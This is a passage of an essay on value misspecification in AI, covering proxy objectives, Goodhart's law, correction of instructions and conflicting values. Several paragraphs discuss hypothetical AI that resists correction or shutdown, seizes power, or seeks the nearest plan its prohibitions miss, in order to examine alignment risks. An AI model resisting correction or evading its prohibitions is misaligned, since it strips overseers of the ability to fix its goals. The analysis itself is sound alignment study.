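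The second condition is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If a law reserved two units for freedom, the agent would have to stop at a = 8 and b = 2, where utility is still 2.77.

The damage may also come late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that the scores are 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources towards the first two, the scores reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the total rises to 20. The agent keeps going until the scores are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. Designers who judged the proxy by its early results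 would have thought it a success.

### Noses and weights

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples all remove some component of value completely. She argues that we could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but software trained on many photographs rarely does. Grace once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but almost none of the others were obviously misshapen. She suspects that the idea that value is fragile dates from when people expected to write values down by hand, and that they didn't revise it when machines began to learn from examples.

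Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy gives freedom no weight, so it is like the face without a nose. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover a specification that includes everything but is slightly wrong. We can test that case in the example by giving the agent other objectives.

| What the agent maximises | Its choice of a and b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ln a + 0.5 ln b | 5 and 5 | 3.22 |
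| 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b | 6 and 4 | 3.18 |
| 0.9 ln a + 0.1 ln b | 9 and 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.51a + 0.49b | As near to 10 and 0 as possible | Falls without limit |

The second row supports Grace, because moving the weights by ten percentage points loses almost no value. The last row shows that a specification can look very close to the right one and still have a disastrous optimum. Its weights are off by only one percentage point, but the objective treats happiness and freedom as interchangeable, so the agent gives everything to whichever has the slightly larger weight.

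Learned values might contain either sort of error. The comparison with faces is reassuring about systems that produce typical examples, as a face generator does, but an optimiser like the Outcome Pump looks for extremes. This is like searching all possible images for the one that a face-recognition program scores highest, which might not look like a face to anyone. However, a planning system could propose ordinary good plans instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. In *Fragility of value vs LLMs*, an online discussion, one participant describes a race between how many steps a system can plan and how hard its makers have made it to find inputs it misjudges.

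People are also much better at recognising a face than a good future. Anyone can see that green goo is not a face, but the outcome of an error in a model of human values might look attractive for years.

### Are other people's values close enough?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith sets out the general argument behind the fragility of value. Two scoring rules may agree about most familiar options, but an extreme optimiser searches far beyond those, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, a top score under the wrong rule is no evidence of true value, and we should expect the chosen future to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

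Moral theories seem to agree on many ordinary cases but diverge on others. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares such theories to train lines that share several stations and then end on opposite sides of the map.

Carlsmith then asks why the argument wouldn't condemn other people's values as well as machines' values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant illusions in place of real friends and discoveries. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of a future that has lost its value. Two utilitarians might agree about nearly everything and still have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. If tiny differences in values are enough to make a future worthless, each would see the other's ideal future as a waste of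 the universe.

Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his summary, one of their premises is that even if we know how evolution or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in other circumstances. Evolution shaped people too, so the premise should make us equally unsure what our descendants will want.

People's values differ, which is a problem for the strongest version of the fragility thesis. If every small difference is ruinous, no specification of "human value" would satisfy people in general. If some differences are harmless, a machine's values might also differ from ours harmlessly. Grace takes the second view. She thinks human values cover a region rather than a single point, so a future shaped by an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other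 person.

A defender of fragility could answer that people mostly give different weights to the same values, while a machine may lack one of them. In the table, people would be spread over the first few rows and the machine might be in the last. That seems plausible, but it is an empirical claim about people, and Carlsmith points out that nobody has yet shown people are similar enough for it to hold.

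### Values or strong optimisation?

The proxy theorem doesn't mention morality. In it, a could be the hours a factory spends making paperclips, and b the hours it spends testing them. A buyer who wants clips that work cares about both, but an agent rewarded only for making clips would cut testing to almost nothing. The paperclip definitions that omitted size or springiness failed in the same way.

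*Take Goodhart Seriously* makes a similar argument about machine learning in general. Training never produces a system that satisfies its objective perfectly, because the data are finite, the model can't represent every possible function and the search for the best model stops early. Some gap would remain even if the developers stated their objective perfectly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. The paper concludes that nobody can identify in advance the point at which this will happen, and calls for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. The argument about training errors applies equally to an AI meant to make paperclips and one meant to be kind.

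So the strength of the optimiser seems to explain more of the danger than the subject of the objective does. The problem might still be worse for values because there are more things to leave out, but only if the paperclip maker can affect nothing except paperclips. An office cares about perhaps a dozen features of a paperclip, while Frankena's list of what people value has dozens of entries, each of which needs a definition. But the office also cares about its staff, its building and the city outside, and it doesn't mention them because an ordinary supplier has no way to turn them into clips. Once a machine can affect everything people care about, an order for paperclips has to take all of it into account, so it has to specify values too.

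In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong long-term goal would leave a world with almost no value, and suggests avoiding AI that optimises in this way. Developers could instead aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to do things like resisting shutdown or seizing power. Those refusals concern the AI's own actions, so they need to hold only in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this with software that sorts pictures of cats, which is reliable enough to use even though some odd images fool it that wouldn't fool a person.

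This does make the specification easier. "Don't resist shutdown" is probably simpler to define than "bring about a good future", and a mistake in it may never matter. But Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with some long-term aims might look for the nearest plan its prohibitions don't cover, much as the pump produced a fatal fall once the user had ruled out explosions. The essay also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

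### Asking and objecting

People rarely give perfect instructions, and they rarely need to. A waiter who isn't sure which milk to bring can ask, and a customer who gets tea instead of coffee can send it back. Once a specification is final, nobody can clarify or correct it. Arbital concludes that fragile values call for some way to recover from errors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much recovery can achieve. Suppose the world is at a = 9 and b = 1. The person only needs to know which attribute they would most like a little more of, and doesn't have to write down a utility function. Here they want more freedom, so they tell the agent to increase b. As the agent shifts one unit at a time from a to b, utility rises from 2.20 to 2.77, 3.04, 3.18 and finally 3.22. At 5 and 5, the person tells the agent to stop. "Increase freedom" is as incomplete as "increase happiness" and would be just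 as ruinous if nobody ever withdrew it, but it works here because it only has to be right for a short time.

If the agent moved eight units before the person looked, it would reach a = 1 and b = 9, where utility is back to 2.20, and any further movement would leave the person worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee therefore requires the agent to change the world slowly compared with how fast people react. It also requires an agent that doesn't waste resources. An agent that might destroy a great deal of freedom for slightly more happiness could do harm at once, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

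Another approach is to forbid the agent to change anything its proxy leaves out. If half the resources were unused, with a = 4 and b = 1, the agent could raise a to 9 without changing b, and utility would rise from 1.39 to 2.20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible state in their model. In practice, the agent would have to know which attributes to leave alone, and the person couldn't supply a complete list of those.

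An agent may also have a reason to prevent correction. If it maximises *a*, it can expect 9.99 if people leave it alone and only 5 if they intervene. Arbital argues that a highly intelligent agent therefore needs a preference for accepting changes to its goals. Someone has to specify that preference too, although that may be easier than specifying everything people value.

Instructions about ordinary things can also be impossible to clarify later. A will is usually about money and possessions, and the person who wrote it can't explain it after they die. Couples and colleagues, however, correct each other about values for years. Mistakes about values may still be harder to notice. A paperclip that doesn't work visibly fails to hold papers together, but if a machine gradually changes what people want, they may see nothing to object to. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for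 cases where an AI's actions influence the values by which people later judge it. For example, people who use AI every day may become more willing to let it act on its own. Café customers may also get used to bad coffee, but one café has much less influence over their standards than a system they consult about everything.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that problems begin when a specification is closed, meaning it no longer changes in response to what happens under it. Suppose an AI assistant must obtain its users' consent before doing anything important, and its designers take "consent" to mean explicit approval. Over time, users become attached to the assistant and approve things they would otherwise have refused. Nobody had to decide beforehand whether that kind of approval counts as consent. Coffee made without beans raises the same kind of question, but here the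 assistant creates the new case by doing its job. Spizzirri thinks a closed specification is often good enough for a limited tool that people monitor.

### People who want different things

Correction also depends on whose objections count, and people object to different things. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on a single scale, so if Berlin was right, no utility function fully represents what people value.

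If a system scores each value separately and rejects only the options that another option beats on every score, several options will usually remain, and the system still has to act. Spizzirri argues that it must then weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time. An instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't specify which value should take priority when they conflict.

Being torn between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two identical cups of coffee will take whichever comes with a free biscuit, but a person torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician usually stays torn if the hospital offers a slightly higher salary. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes a similar distinction and argues that machines should be able to represent being torn.

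Eckersley's main evidence comes from theorems about populations by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them combines four principles that many people find hard to reject. Together, the principles rank populations in a circle, which can be shown with invented numbers for how well each person's life goes. Any number above zero means the life is worth living, though 3 is still very low.

| Change | Verdict | Reason |
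|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 people at 100 to the same people at 101, plus 999,000 people at 1 | Not worse | The original people gain, and the added lives are worth living |
| From there to a million people at 2 | At least as good | Everyone is now equal, and the total is higher |
| From there to a million people at 3 | Better | Everyone gains |
| From there back to 1,000 people at 100 | At least as good | Excellent lives outweigh any number of barely good ones |

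Together, the four verdicts imply that the first population is better than itself. No consistent ranking of all populations can agree with all four, whether someone writes the ranking by hand or a machine learns it from people's choices.

Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open, and he proves that at least two steps in the circle must stay open. If only the last step were left open, the first three would still imply that a million people at 3 are better than 1,000 people at 100. That would settle the last step and contradict the principle behind it. A machine could instead assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each principle must add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being wrong.

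Ordering coffee doesn't raise the conflicts this theorem describes, but Eckersley argues that hospitals and governments do face them, for instance when they compare policies by the number and quality of the years of life they save. People can still write a complete objective by rejecting one of the theorem's principles, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into powerful systems while people disagree so much about which principle to give up.

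Ordinary words can produce contradictions too. One grain of sand isn't a heap, 10,000 grains are, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something into a heap. Counting each added grain separately, that makes 10,001 claims, at least one of which must be false. But if we spread the doubt evenly, each claim can still be about 99.99% likely to be true. The conflict between principles about populations involves only four claims, so they must be far less likely to be true on average. In this respect, the conflict between values is worse than everyday vagueness.

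### Settling a dispute

Many ordinary words are also contested. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables, because importers paid duty on vegetables but not on fruit. Großmann describes a case in which the two kinds of dispute overlap. Researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a language-processing system but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

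Disputes about words are usually easier to end than disputes about values. The court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, customs officers applied the decision, and everyone else could go on calling tomatoes whatever they liked. When a court rules on euthanasia, many people on the losing side still think the ruling is wrong, and they don't accept that the judges were merely choosing a definition.

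One answer is to look for a procedure that people on both sides consider fair. Großmann discusses a proposal for AI to follow principles that come out of a fair process instead of a fixed set of values. He thinks this is more plausible than assuming a single correct system of values, but objects that someone then has to define a fair process. That is true, although people often agree on procedures when they disagree about results. Voters, for example, don't need a complete theory of fairness to accept an election they lost.

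Even one person's values may be impossible to write down as rules. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that however carefully someone drew up a code for living well, they would eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong to them. For example, someone with a strict rule against lying might think it wrong to tell a murderer where a friend is hiding.

McDowell didn't think this made ethics a special case. He supported the argument with Wittgenstein's example of continuing a series of numbers, which in his view rests on training, just as addition does. So his argument gives only limited support to the idea that values are harder than words. Addition and kindness still differ in practice, because a pocket calculator gives the answers we want by following a written rule for addition, and nobody has written a comparable rule for kindness. McDowell's claim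 leaves open whether a machine could learn kindness from examples, as children do.

### From what people do to what they should do

Spizzirri's argument also relies on David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do. When a person tells a machine which of two answers they prefer, the record is the same whether they are expressing a deep conviction, following fashion or misreading the question. Spizzirri rejects the reply that designers can assume people have a utility function and estimate it from the data, because that assumption is itself a view about values.

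Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" exists, but Kripke's sceptic pointed to a similar gap in language. Repeatedly answering 28 to 19 + 19 doesn't make 28 correct. In practice, we bridge that gap with shared assumptions, such as that a person who forgets to carry a digit has made a mistake. A machine that infers preferences needs the same kind of assumptions, even for a preference as simple as wanting fruit for breakfast.

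The more important difference is that people share fewer assumptions about values. Nearly everyone who sees the missing digit will withdraw the answer 28, but two people can discuss eating meat for years, agree about every fact concerning animals and farming, and still disagree about which of them is mistaken. A machine that has to decide what is best for everybody cannot avoid that question, though a machine carrying out one person's request usually can.

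### A world that wanted only diamond

Values may not be a special case. A commenter on Arbital's complexity of value page pointed out that even people who wanted only diamond wouldn't be ready to fix a definition forever, because they would still have to decide about carbon-14, gambles, infinite totals and whatever physicists discover next. The commenter thinks no realistic objective is simple and certain enough to fix forever, and isn't convinced that differences among realistic objectives matter for policy.

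The length of a definition could matter if people get only one attempt. Suppose that each bit has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and that any wrong bit is fatal. A 100-bit definition of diamond would be flawless about 90% of the time. Arbital's 1,000-byte definition of happiness has 8,000 bits and would be flawless about once in 3,000 attempts. The assumption that any wrong bit is fatal is much too pessimistic, as Grace's argument suggests, but the longer definition still has more places for errors. If people can correct mistakes, a longer definition mainly means more work.

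According to a reply to the commenter, the important question is whether the difficulty extends to limited tasks. If people were unsure only about humanity's long-term destiny, and had simple, reliable ways to tell good results from catastrophic ones, they could build an AI for limited tasks and leave the bigger question for later. But the same difficulty may affect small requests, such as pausing when someone presses a button, or painting all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars. People don't need to agree about ethics to know when the painting is finished, but someone still has to tell the machine that "all the cars" doesn't include new ones it could build, unless it already interprets the request that way.
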